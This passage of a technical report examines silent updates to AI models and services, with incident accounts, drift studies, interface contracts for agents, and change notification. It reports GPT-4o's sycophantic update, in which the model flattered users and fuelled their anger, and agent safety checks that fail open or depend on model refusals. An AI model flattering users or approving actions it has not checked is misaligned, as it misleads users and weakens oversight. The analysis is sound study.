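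Some flips occur even when no one has tried to improve the model. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data, which differed only in their random starting values. Both were right 78.3 per cent of the time, but they differed on 10.4 per cent of the images. If each classifier was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would introduce errors on 5.2 per cent of all images without improving overall accuracy.

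One way to reduce flips is *distillation*, which trains the new model partly to imitate the old one's outputs. Ordinary distillation also copies the old model's mistakes. Yan and colleagues therefore devised *focal distillation*, which adds this penalty to the usual training loss, summed over the training examples:

[α + β · (1 if the old model was right, otherwise 0)] × (distance between the two models' outputs).

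With the paper's settings of α = 1 and β = 5, the method penalizes a departure from the old model six times as heavily where the old model was right as where it was wrong. The experiments used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and two networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50.

| Update | Training | Error of new model | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained again | Ordinary | 30.29% | 6.44% |
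| | Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 25.85% | 4.89% |
| | Focal distillation | 26.53% | 2.92% |
| ResNet-18 on half the data to ResNet-50 on all of it | Ordinary | 23.81% | 3.56% |
| | Focal distillation | 27.90% | 2.44% |

Focal distillation reduces accuracy negligibly when the new model resembles the old one, but considerably when the new model is much better. In the last update, the old model's error was about 35 per cent. Ordinary training cut it by more than 11 points and focal distillation by only about 8, so focal distillation lost roughly a third of the improvement to avoid about one flip in every hundred images.

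*Ensembles*, which average the outputs of several separately trained models, avoid this trade-off. When the old and new systems were both ensembles of 16 networks, the flip rate fell to 1.70 per cent and the error to 25.98 per cent. But each answer takes about 16 times as much computing, which Yan and colleagues consider impractical at scale.

Researchers have since extended the idea. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes "robustness negative flips", cases where an update loses the old model's resistance to attack. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) cites studies that use negative flips to measure what language models lose between versions. Only the provider can apply these training methods, though, and it doesn't have each customer's cases or know which ones matter most to them.

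### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, all under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that the company had to withdraw. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

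OpenAI's staff knew about the update, but the company didn't announce it because it expected users to notice little difference. Before the release, some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, mainly in tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The formal test results were generally good, and the small share of users who trialled the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on those results despite the testers' doubts, and later said this was the wrong decision.

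OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It watched usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that there was a problem with the model's behavior. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which was another change under the same name. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In April it could have announced that the model was changing, but it couldn't have warned users about the sycophancy, because it had not measured sycophancy.

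### Anthropic's infrastructure faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the servers and software that ran its Claude models, rather than in the models' weights.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version able to take in much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread the load between servers unintentionally misrouted more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others. On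 Amazon's Bedrock platform the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 per cent, so customers' experience of the same model also depended on where they bought it.

Anthropic introduced the second fault, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips, on 25 August. It occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.

The third involved numerical precision. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible *token*, a word or piece of a word, and drawing one of the likelier ones. In December 2024 engineers had found that the TPU software sometimes dropped the likeliest token, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to some steps using 16-bit numbers while others used 32-bit numbers. Probabilities of 0.2501 and 0.2503, for instance, both become 0.25 in the 16-bit format, so a 16-bit step treats the two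 tokens as equally likely while a 32-bit step ranks one higher.

On 26 August the engineers released a repair and removed the workaround. This exposed a separate bug they hadn't known about, which the workaround had been hiding. The bug was in a fast approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, and it sometimes made the method give completely wrong results. In the cruise-control example, by contrast, a correction did harm because it stayed in place after somebody repaired the error beneath it.

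Anthropic's engineers knew about each change but not its effects. Their tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations they could read. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load change. The company posted updates on its public status page under the title *Model output quality* (2025) and declared the incident resolved on 17 September.

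The faults were in the systems that ran Sonnet 4, so pinning a snapshot of the model would not have helped. Anthropic also could not have sent a useful warning about bugs it hadn't found. A public log of server changes might have helped, because a customer whose results worsened on 29 August could have compared that date with the log.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another series of complaints to three changes in the software around the models. The changes affected Claude Code, Cowork, and Anthropic's kit for building agents. Developers who called the models directly saw no change. As Willison (2026) remarked in a blog post, the complaints were well founded, although the models had not caused the problems.

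On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. A message inside the product explained the change to users. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting more visible, but most people left it at medium. On 7 April the company reversed the change.

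On 26 March, Anthropic engineers tried to save costs by having Claude Code discard the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug made the program discard it again at every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The bug arose from the interaction between Claude Code's handling of the conversation, Anthropic's programming interface and the models' reasoning feature. It got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to find it.

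Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models for review. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the code of the related components, while Opus 4.6 did not find it. One trial on a known bug is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with a fault that a reviewer could not see by reading one component alone.

On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the text between tool uses to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, the company ran a broader set of tests. Both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3 per cent lower on one of them, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

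| Change | Started | Ended | Days | Did the company tell users when it made the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 5 | No |
| Sonnet 4 routing error | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 (first fix) | 30 | No, unaware of the error |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 | No, unaware of the error |
| Compiler bug | 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9 to 17 | No, unaware of the error |
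| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 | Yes |
| Discarded reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 | No, unaware of the error |
| Limit on length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 | Its account mentions no notice |

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems, but the first complaints in 2026 were again hard to tell from normal variation. The promises may have concerned the model servers rather than the products around them. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, test every system-prompt change on each model, and release risky changes gradually.

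All these accounts come from the companies involved, which chose what to publish. They are unusually detailed about causes, but they cover only faults that users complained about.

### Measurements from outside

The best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose greatly. GPT-4 also got better at questions that require combining several facts, and both models made more formatting mistakes in code.

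A common objection is that the study partly counted a changed format as lost ability. If a new version puts markers around its code so that a chat window displays it neatly, a test that runs the whole reply as a program will fail even when the code is correct. This is a good reason not to conclude that the model had become worse at programming, but a downstream component that runs the reply unedited will still fail.

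The study also compared versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different, so it can't show that any single snapshot changed. Chen and colleagues did ask the same version the same questions twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that the answers disagreed in 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of cases, and argues that every study of this kind needs such a check. Measurements of negative flips need it too. If an unchanged model switches between right and wrong on 2.8 per cent of cases, about 1.4 per cent will look like negative flips, nearly half of the 3 per cent in the worked example.

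Later researchers monitored hosted models continuously, using statistical tests that could detect very small changes. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 *endpoints*, each a particular model at a particular provider, every hour, some for four months or more. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved models whose weights anyone can download. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

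A second study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), checked 53 cheap endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. This rate isn't comparable with the first study's because the methods and endpoints differed. Together AI's change log confirmed one case, where the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to an entirely different model with 14 billion. Most of the other changes in both studies remain unexplained. The tests can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, or show whether customers' results got worse.

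Other studies looked at behaviour that customers would notice. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests from early October with mid-August results from the SpiralBench benchmark. The balance of helpful and harmful behaviour in long conversations with GPT-5 had reversed, although the model's name was the same. A difference between the two test set-ups could have caused this, but GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same, which makes that explanation less likely.

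*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an apparent change even in a dated snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An effect that the model had when evaluating AI agents averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the test software could also produce eight exact zeros, and OpenAI has not confirmed a change. The 2025 monitoring study found no change in this snapshot between June and December of that year.

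A setting can also hide a change in the weights. Kaplan trained versions of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice with varying shares of subtly harmful advice. When the models reasoned before answering, a version trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan made these changes deliberately, so the results don't show how often providers' updates have the same effect. But they do show that a provider who tests an update at one reasoning setting can't assume the result holds for customers who use another.

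### Updating everyone at once, or letting customers wait

Providers have good reasons to change a model without waiting for their customers. When a provider finds a jailbreak, customers who stay on the old version remain exposed, and a detailed advance warning could help attackers. Providers also need to act quickly when an update goes wrong. OpenAI's overnight system prompt change reduced the sycophancy before the full withdrawal was complete, and users didn't have to do anything. Keeping old versions available is also expensive, because each needs computing capacity even if few customers use it. Providers eventually retire snapshots for this reason, so pinning a version only postpones the change.

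The case for pinning is that customers can test a new version before they depend on it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies treat a hosted model like any other outside software and use "compatibility gates", automatic tests that block an update until it meets stated standards. The screening company could then weigh the 50 repaired cases against the 30 broken ones, a judgement the provider can't make for every customer. If each broken case did more than 5/3 times the harm that each repair prevented, the company would do better to keep the old version, even though it is less accurate.

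These reasons for speed don't justify silence afterwards. A provider can close a security hole at once and later record the date and the component changed, without describing the hole. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring providers to log changes to prompts, filters, routing and similar parts within a fixed period. This would matter most for the parts that a snapshot doesn't fix, because customers can't stay on an old version of them.

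## What an interface contract has to state

A customer can't test whether a new version breaks anything until somebody has written down what the customer depends on. An *interface contract* records what a component relies on in its inputs and surroundings and what is guaranteed about its output. The invented screening company's contract with the outside firm could have four layers.

*Format* covers fields and types. The model's reply must contain a score that is a number between 0 and 1. Software can check this on every message with almost no computation. The check catches a missing score or the word "high" in place of a number, the kind of error that typed interfaces stopped in Paul and Nandy's test system. It doesn't catch a wrong score that is still a number between 0 and 1.

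*Meaning* covers units, scale and normalisation. Here the score must estimate the probability that the message is harmful. Two numbers can look alike but measure different things. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter to a mix-up of metric and imperial units. A program can rarely detect such a mismatch from one value, so somebody has to compare many scores with whether the messages were actually harmful.

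*Behaviour* covers performance over many cases, including error rates, the distribution of outputs, and how often a language model refuses a request. The company could require at least 340 of a fixed set of 400 harmful messages to score above 0.8.

*Surroundings* covers permissions, network access and the people watching. Engineers often record these conditions where no program reads them. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a page-fetching feature in Khoj, an open-source assistant. According to a note in the code's history, the feature must stay off wherever several people share the program. Once an administrator turns it on, every user's chat can use it, and an ordinary account could then reach pages that only the host machine should access. A surroundings layer in the contract would also record whether a test environment can reach the internet, which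 some operators got wrong in 2026.

The recalibration passes three of the four layers:

| Layer | Condition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The score is a number from 0 to 1 | Met | Met |
| Meaning | The score is the probability of harm | Roughly met; scores too high | Met more closely |
| Behaviour | At least 340 of 400 harmful messages score above 0.8 | 360 | 95 |
| Surroundings | Reviewers read every queued message within an hour | Met | Met |

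The meaning layer misses the change here and also does harm. The old scores didn't meet it, so a firm that took it seriously would have felt obliged to recalibrate. The behaviour layer works because it includes the number 0.8, which the company chose and the firm didn't know.

Behavioural conditions need enough test cases, though. Two dozen harmful messages would be enough to reveal a fall in the share caught from 90 to 24 per cent. The company would need about 670 to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a fall from 90 to 87 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

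### Contracts between pieces of ordinary code

The word "contract" comes from Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel and called his method *design by contract*. The method uses three kinds of condition. A *precondition* must be true before one piece of code calls another, and the caller is responsible for it. A *postcondition* must be true when the called code finishes, and that code is responsible for it as long as the precondition held. An *invariant* is true before and after every operation. For a withdrawal from a bank account, the precondition might be that the amount does not exceed the balance, the postcondition might be that the balance has fallen by exactly that amount, and the invariant might be that the balance is never negative.

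This division also determines who has to fix a failure. If a program tries to withdraw more than the balance, its maintainers are at fault, and the account's maintainers needn't guess what the caller meant. In the Cloudflare outage, the limit of 200 features was a precondition of the bot module, and no check enforced it before the file was distributed.

David Parnas's 1972 principle of *information hiding* is that each module should hide one design decision that is likely to change, so that other modules can't come to depend on it. He compared two designs for a small indexing program. In one, each module carried out a processing step, and all of them relied on how the text was laid out in memory, so a new layout would have meant changing every module. In the other, a single module stored the text and the others called it to get characters, so a new layout affected only that module.

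### Why learned components resist both

Nobody can write a full postcondition for the screening model, because that would require an exact definition of a harmful message, which the company lacks. Weng and colleagues state formally that a postcondition for ordinary code can follow from the code itself, but one for a call to a language model holds only where the surrounding program checks the reply.

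Information hiding fails for a related reason. A model's weights are the design decision that is likely to change, and all its outputs depend on them. Parnas's storage module could change its layout and still return exactly the same characters, but a retrained model almost always gives some different answers.

Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, observed that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whether or not the contract includes it. Engineers call this *Hyrum's law*. The support team that suspends users at an average score of 0.6 is an example. The law also applies to ordinary software, but there a careful maintainer can usually keep the observable behaviour the same.

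It is risky for a program to depend on a model's refusals. Weng and colleagues examined 60 weaknesses in agent programs where a bad reply from the model could cause harm, and 22 never caused harm in tests. In 15 of those 22, the model or a safety system around it had declined to produce the bad reply, and the program had no adequate check of its own. If the provider released a model that refused less often, the program could become unsafe without any change to its code.

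### Checking data against a schema

Engineers automated part of the contract for training data before language-model agents were common. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argued that errors in input data can cancel out any gain from a better algorithm, and described the system Google used to check for them. According to ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper*, hundreds of Google's product teams used the system on more than 700 pipelines.

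The contract is a *schema*, which lists the features in the data, the type of each, whether it must be present, and which values it may take. For each new batch of data, one program computes summary statistics and another compares them with the schema. If the outside firm's schema allows only English, Spanish and French, and some messages in a batch are marked Portuguese, the second program reports an anomaly. According to TensorFlow (2018), Google's machine-learning software project, developers then either fix the data or, if the change is legitimate, update the schema.

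A third program generates artificial data that obeys the schema and runs the training code on it. If the code takes the logarithm of a message's length and the schema allows a length of zero, the code fails. The developers then learn that their code relied on a condition missing from the schema.

Every value can be legal while the mix of values changes. The public tool therefore also compares distributions. For categories, it uses the largest change in the share of any one value:

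d = max |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of value i in the old and new data. If English falls from 70 to 55 per cent, Spanish stays at 20 and French rises from 10 to 25, then d is 15 percentage points. A developer who had set the limit at 10 would get an alert.

The same limit would have missed the recalibration. If the company sorted its scores into two groups, above and below 0.8, the share above would have fallen from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, a change of only 4 percentage points. A general-purpose limit doesn't account for the company acting only on the small group above 0.8.

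Other gaps lie in the data itself. *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, a paper on Amazon's checking tool, notes that many data sources have no schema and that engineers commonly replace missing entries with default values, which can change a model's predictions unexpectedly. A format check would not catch such a default if it had the right type.

Researchers have since applied the same two checks, fixed rules and a comparison of distributions, to what agents do. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an agent's *drift* as a weighted sum of how far the agent is breaking its rules (60 per cent by default) and how far its recent mix of actions differs from a reference period (40 per cent). Both parts run from 0 to 1, so an agent that broke no rules but shared no actions with the reference period would score 0.4. An upgrade that let the agent do its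 work in fewer steps would also raise the score, so somebody still has to decide whether a change is a fault.

### Contracts for agents and their tools

An agent usually learns what a tool does from a description. Under the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, a tool server lists each tool's name, a plain-language description of its purpose, and a schema for its inputs. The schema covers format, and the rest of the contract, if it appears at all, is in the description. In the Agent2Agent protocol, agents declare their skills to each other on "agent cards". Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) notes that the cards are for finding agents and routing work to them, not for enforcement. An agent can declare one capability and carry out another without anything in the chain of delegation detecting it. Red Hat is promoting its own remedy, a program that tests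 agents against their declarations.

Weng and colleagues studied what conditions 40 popular open-source agent systems enforce at 496 places where they call a language model. For each call, one AI agent described the job the call had to do, without saying how the code did it. A second agent, which never saw the code, worked out what conditions the job required. A third extracted the conditions that the code enforced, and a fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers checked all or a sample of the results from each step.

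At 82 per cent of these places, the code ran checks both before and after the call. It met every required condition at only 5.3 per cent of them, and the median place met a third of the conditions. The checks mostly concerned form, such as whether a reply could be parsed. Many other conditions appeared only as requests in the prompt. TradingAgents, for example, prompts its model to choose at most eight market indicators from a list of exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

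The research-writing program STORM asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests a reply of "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so it treats a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer as approval. A new model version with slightly different wording could disable this safeguard, even though every reply would still be valid text.

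A check can also fail without the next component receiving an error. Google's Gemini CLI, a programming agent, has an optional feature that asks a model whether an action complies with a security policy. If the request fails or the reply is empty, the feature returns "allow". Two later safeguards would block the action if they received an error, but they receive an ordinary approval.

The 5.3 per cent figure overstates the danger. The required conditions were reconstructed, and other analysts might have drawn up somewhat different ones. Only 114 of the 1,697 gaps, or 7 per cent, involved a missing condition that would have blocked or narrowed a route to a security failure. But the screening also excluded gaps that led only to failed runs or worse output, harms that silent changes often cause. The share of gaps that matter for handoffs is therefore probably higher than 7 per cent.

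Written conditions help when a program enforces them. Weng and colleagues triggered 38 of the weaknesses and patched each one to enforce the missing condition, sometimes with a single line of code. Every patch stopped the original failure, but only 23 closed the weakness completely. *WebAgents* (2026) reports a system that blocked all 716 deliberate violations of its contracts and accepted all 295 harmless comparison runs. The researchers used stand-ins for outside services and derived the violations from guarantees already in the contracts, so the test couldn't reveal a missing guarantee.

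Contracts for whole agents have to allow for variation. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) replaces the single correct output with a set of acceptable outcomes, which can include declining to answer or passing the case to a person. Bhardwaj's contracts distinguish hard rules, which an agent must never break, from soft rules, which it may break briefly. The agent must complete a session without breaking any hard rule with probability at least *p*. With at least the same probability, it must also recover within *k* steps whenever the share of soft rules it meets falls below 1 − *δ*. For example, if there are ten soft rules, *δ* is 0.1 and *k* is 3, an agent that breaks two soft rules at once has three steps to get back to meeting at least nine.

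In 1,980 sessions with seven models, agents under such contracts complied with the hard rules 88 to 100 per cent of the time. Bhardwaj, who designed both the contracts and the benchmark, also reports that the contracts caught 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. This is unsurprising, because an agent without a contract has no rules to count violations against.

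Enforcement can also come too late. *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that a program learns how many tokens a model call has used only after the call ends. A limit on token use can therefore prevent the next call but can't stop the current one from exceeding it.

Good contracts for two agents don't guarantee a good contract for the pair. Bhardwaj's first paper calculated the reliability of a chain by multiplying the reliabilities of its agents, which assumes that they fail independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested that assumption on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90 per cent of the tasks where at least one failed.

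This matters most when one agent is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. Suppose a writer and a reviewer each fail on 10 per cent of tasks. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 per cent. With the measured overlap, both would fail on about 9.5 per cent, so the reviewer would add almost nothing. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly, but choosing one from another company brought no significant further reduction. The contract therefore has to state whether the components fail on the same cases, as well as the error rate of each.

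### Version numbers

Software developers often summarise a change to a contract in a version number such as 2.4.1. By a common convention, the first number rises when a release breaks existing uses, the second when it adds something compatible, and the third when it only fixes faults. These numbers are unreliable even for ordinary code. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) cites research showing that about a third of library releases contain breaking changes despite their version labels.

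The convention fits models badly. The update that repaired 50 cases and broke 30 did not change the format, so a maintainer might reasonably raise only the second number. If every negative flip counted as a breaking change, however, nearly every retraining would raise the first number, and customers would learn nothing from it. Separate numbers for format and behaviour would help. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* offers a partial version of this, letting engineers keep an agent's operating limits in a separate document with its own version when the limits change faster than the behaviour. But maintainers choose a number based on what they think they changed, and the outside firm would probably have labelled its recalibration a repair.

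### Testing an upgrade before activating it

Qin and colleagues therefore propose that a system test each new version itself before using it. They studied robots whose skills, such as grasping, come as separate modules, and they identified four ways an upgrade can fail:

- *Interface breakage*: the robot's planner calls the new version on outdated assumptions.
- *Policy breakage*: the new version does things that the existing safety rules don't adequately cover.
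- *Behavioural regression*: the robot may complete more tasks, but unsafe or abnormal behaviour increases.
- *Recovery degradation*: when the new version fails, the system can no longer return to the old version, use a fallback or stop safely.

In one example, a new grasping module uses 40 per cent more force and skips an optional alignment check. It succeeds more often, and its force stays below the safety limit, so it breaks no rule that applies to individual actions. But the rollback procedure relied on the alignment check, and the people who removed the check would have needed to know that.

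Their system compares the new version with the old one on all four points and then tries it in isolation. The system then runs the new version in *shadow deployment*, where it receives the same live inputs as the old one but cannot control the robot. If the new version passes, the system activates it, continues to monitor it, and can restore the old version.

The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. They prepared 18 harmless upgrades and 24 faulty ones. The initial comparison accepted all the harmless upgrades and blocked 18 of the faulty ones. The other six had faults small enough to fall within the thresholds. The published breakdown lists no upgrades as blocked by the recovery check, although the researchers had planted recovery faults.

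They then compared three policies over six rounds of upgrades, repeated with 15 random seeds. The final round gave these averages:

| | Never upgrade | Upgrade at once | Upgrade after checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The safety gain is large, but Qin and colleagues' averages don't support their claim that the checks also preserve most of the benefit of upgrading. Upgrading immediately raised task completion by 7.4 points over never upgrading, while upgrading after checks raised it by 1.9, about a quarter as much. The difference between the two upgrade policies could be due to chance, because results varied widely between seeds.

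Shadow deployment caught 40 per cent of the regressions found before activation, including all cases of unstable retrying, which the isolated trials missed. Restoring the old version worked in about 80 per cent of attempts. The rate may be lower on real robots, because a simulator can reset an arm instantly, while a real arm may be holding something.

The case study is a weak guide to other systems. It covers one simulated arm with three skills, and the researchers planted faults in the same four categories that their checks cover. They acknowledge both limits. A real fault may fit none of the four categories, and a hosted model has no equivalent of a gripper's force limit.

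### Who writes the tests

Developers object that contracts slow their work and go stale. Another of Qin and colleagues' experiments supports the first complaint. Their system blocked every faulty upgrade under all three sets of operating rules tested. But it also appears to have rejected many harmless upgrades, from 54 per cent under the most relaxed rules to 64 per cent under the strictest. The paper calls these figures false-accept rates, which can't be right if the system accepted no faulty upgrades. The checks took between a few thousandths of a second and five seconds per upgrade, so the main drawback was lost improvements.

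Contracts go stale when nobody has the job of updating them. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, argues that the contracts between agents and tools need a named owner, because tools can change without any recorded event. Iyer based this conclusion on an analysis of model teams, not on observation of real ones. Updates can also make a contract wrong. For example, a developer facing a data anomaly late on a Friday can clear it fastest by editing the schema to allow the bad value.

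One way to answer both complaints is to let consumers write the tests. In ordinary software, each downstream team can give the upstream team a small set of tests covering only what it uses, and the upstream team runs them all before a release. Upstream maintainers can still change anything that no test covers. An outdated test tends to fail visibly, and the team that wrote it has a reason to fix it. The screening company would have supplied its 400 harmful messages and its minimum of 340, and the recalibrated model would have failed with 95. The support team would have had to identify itself to the upstream team to supply a test.

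If a component's outputs vary, its contract needs a statistical pass mark. *AgentAssay* (2026) passes a version only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate reaches the contract's threshold. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a version that succeeds in 48 of 50 trials fails, because its true rate could plausibly be as low as 88 per cent. The same success rate over 100 trials, 96 successes, would pass because the larger sample raises the lower limit to about 91 per cent.

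There is little evidence that consumer-written tests work between AI companies and their customers. The screening company might not be allowed to share its users' messages, and the AI firm could end up training its model to pass the tests. If 1,000 customers each supplied a test that a harmless release had a 1 per cent chance of failing, about ten tests would fail at every release. The firm couldn't block a release over every failed test, but it could use the failures to decide which customers to warn.

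## How notice of a change is given and lost

A firm that knows which customers a release will affect still has to warn them in a way that changes what they do, which takes six steps. The table applies these steps to the invented firm's recalibration and lists the records that would show an investigator where the notice failed.

| Step | How it could fail | Record that would show the failure |
|---|---|---|
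| Recognise that the change matters | The firm's engineers see a routine repair and send nothing | The release log, with the reason for sending no notice |
| Find who depends on the component | The firm writes to the router's engineers but not the support team | Access logs for the scores, compared with the mailing list |
| Write what changed and what to recheck | The notice reads "improved calibration" | The text of the notice |
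| Deliver it | It goes to somebody who has left the company | A delivery receipt for each recipient |
| Get it read | It sits in a shared inbox over a long weekend | The name of whoever opened it, and the time |
| Get it acted on | The engineers agree to lower the cut-off and forget | A new cut-off, or a signed decision to keep the old one |

The first record is the easiest to omit, because an engineer who thinks a change is harmless has no reason to write it down. Sometimes a tool behaves differently even though its maintainer has changed nothing and so has nothing to announce. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 published servers eleven times over eleven weeks. They kept every server at the same version, yet seven tools began to answer differently. Three did so after the researchers reinstalled the same version, possibly because other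 software that the tools relied on had changed.

Better wording would fix the third failure with little effort. "Improved calibration" is true but doesn't help the router's engineers. The firm could have written that high scores are now lower, that messages still rank in the same order, that a message that used to score 0.80 now scores about 0.55, and that anyone who uses a fixed cut-off should choose it again. It could have written all of this without knowing any customer's cut-off.

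### Choosing a channel

A *changelog*, a published list of changes, can reach people the maintainer has never heard of, including undeclared consumers, but only if they look. It is often most useful after a change, when a customer whose results have got worse can compare the date of the decline with the dates on the list.

A *deprecation date* is the date after which an old feature may stop working. The project behind the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI agents to tools, uses such dates. In July, it promised to keep several outgoing features working for at least twelve months (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) made twelve months the minimum for all deprecations and added a public register of them. Anyone who ignores the date will find out when the feature disappears. The recalibration removed nothing, so a deprecation date would not suit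 it.

A *dependency register* lists who uses which component, so the maintainer can write to them directly. Undeclared consumers are missing from it by definition.

Messages between programs arrive quickly and don't need a person to read them, but this means the receiving program may adapt to a change without any overseer learning of it.

With *required acknowledgement*, each recipient must confirm that they received the notice, and the sender follows up with those who haven't. Unlike with the other channels, the sender can find out when a notice has been lost. But it takes both sides time, and people can acknowledge a message they haven't understood.

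### The tool-list-changed notification

In the Model Context Protocol, the *client* is the program that calls a server's tools for a model and its user. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025) describes the original way of announcing changes. A server declares in advance whether it will notify the client when its list of tools changes. A server that has declared it will send these notifications should do so, but is not required to.

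The message that a server's tool list has changed contains only its own name, `notifications/tools/list_changed`, and a protocol version. It doesn't identify the tool or describe the change. To find the difference, the client has to request the whole list again and compare it with a saved copy. Model Context Protocol (2025) uses notifications for messages that need no response, so the server gets no confirmation that the client did anything.

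The July 2026 version made these notices optional for the client. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), a client opens a long-lived connection and lists the kinds of notice it wants, and the server must not send any others. The server's first message acknowledges the subscription and lists the kinds it will supply, so the client can tell at once if the server doesn't announce tool changes. But nothing confirms that the client received or used a later notice. The Model Context Protocol documentation for Python developers presents this as a convenience: "you never check whether anyone is listening".

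The new version no longer redelivers missed messages over the web, so a broken connection can lose a notice for good. Over a local channel, the client has to subscribe again after reconnecting because the server does not store the earlier subscription. As a partial safeguard, each tool list now includes a hint about how long the client may treat it as fresh. If the hint is ten minutes, a client that requests a new list whenever the old one expires will find a change within about ten minutes, even without a notice.

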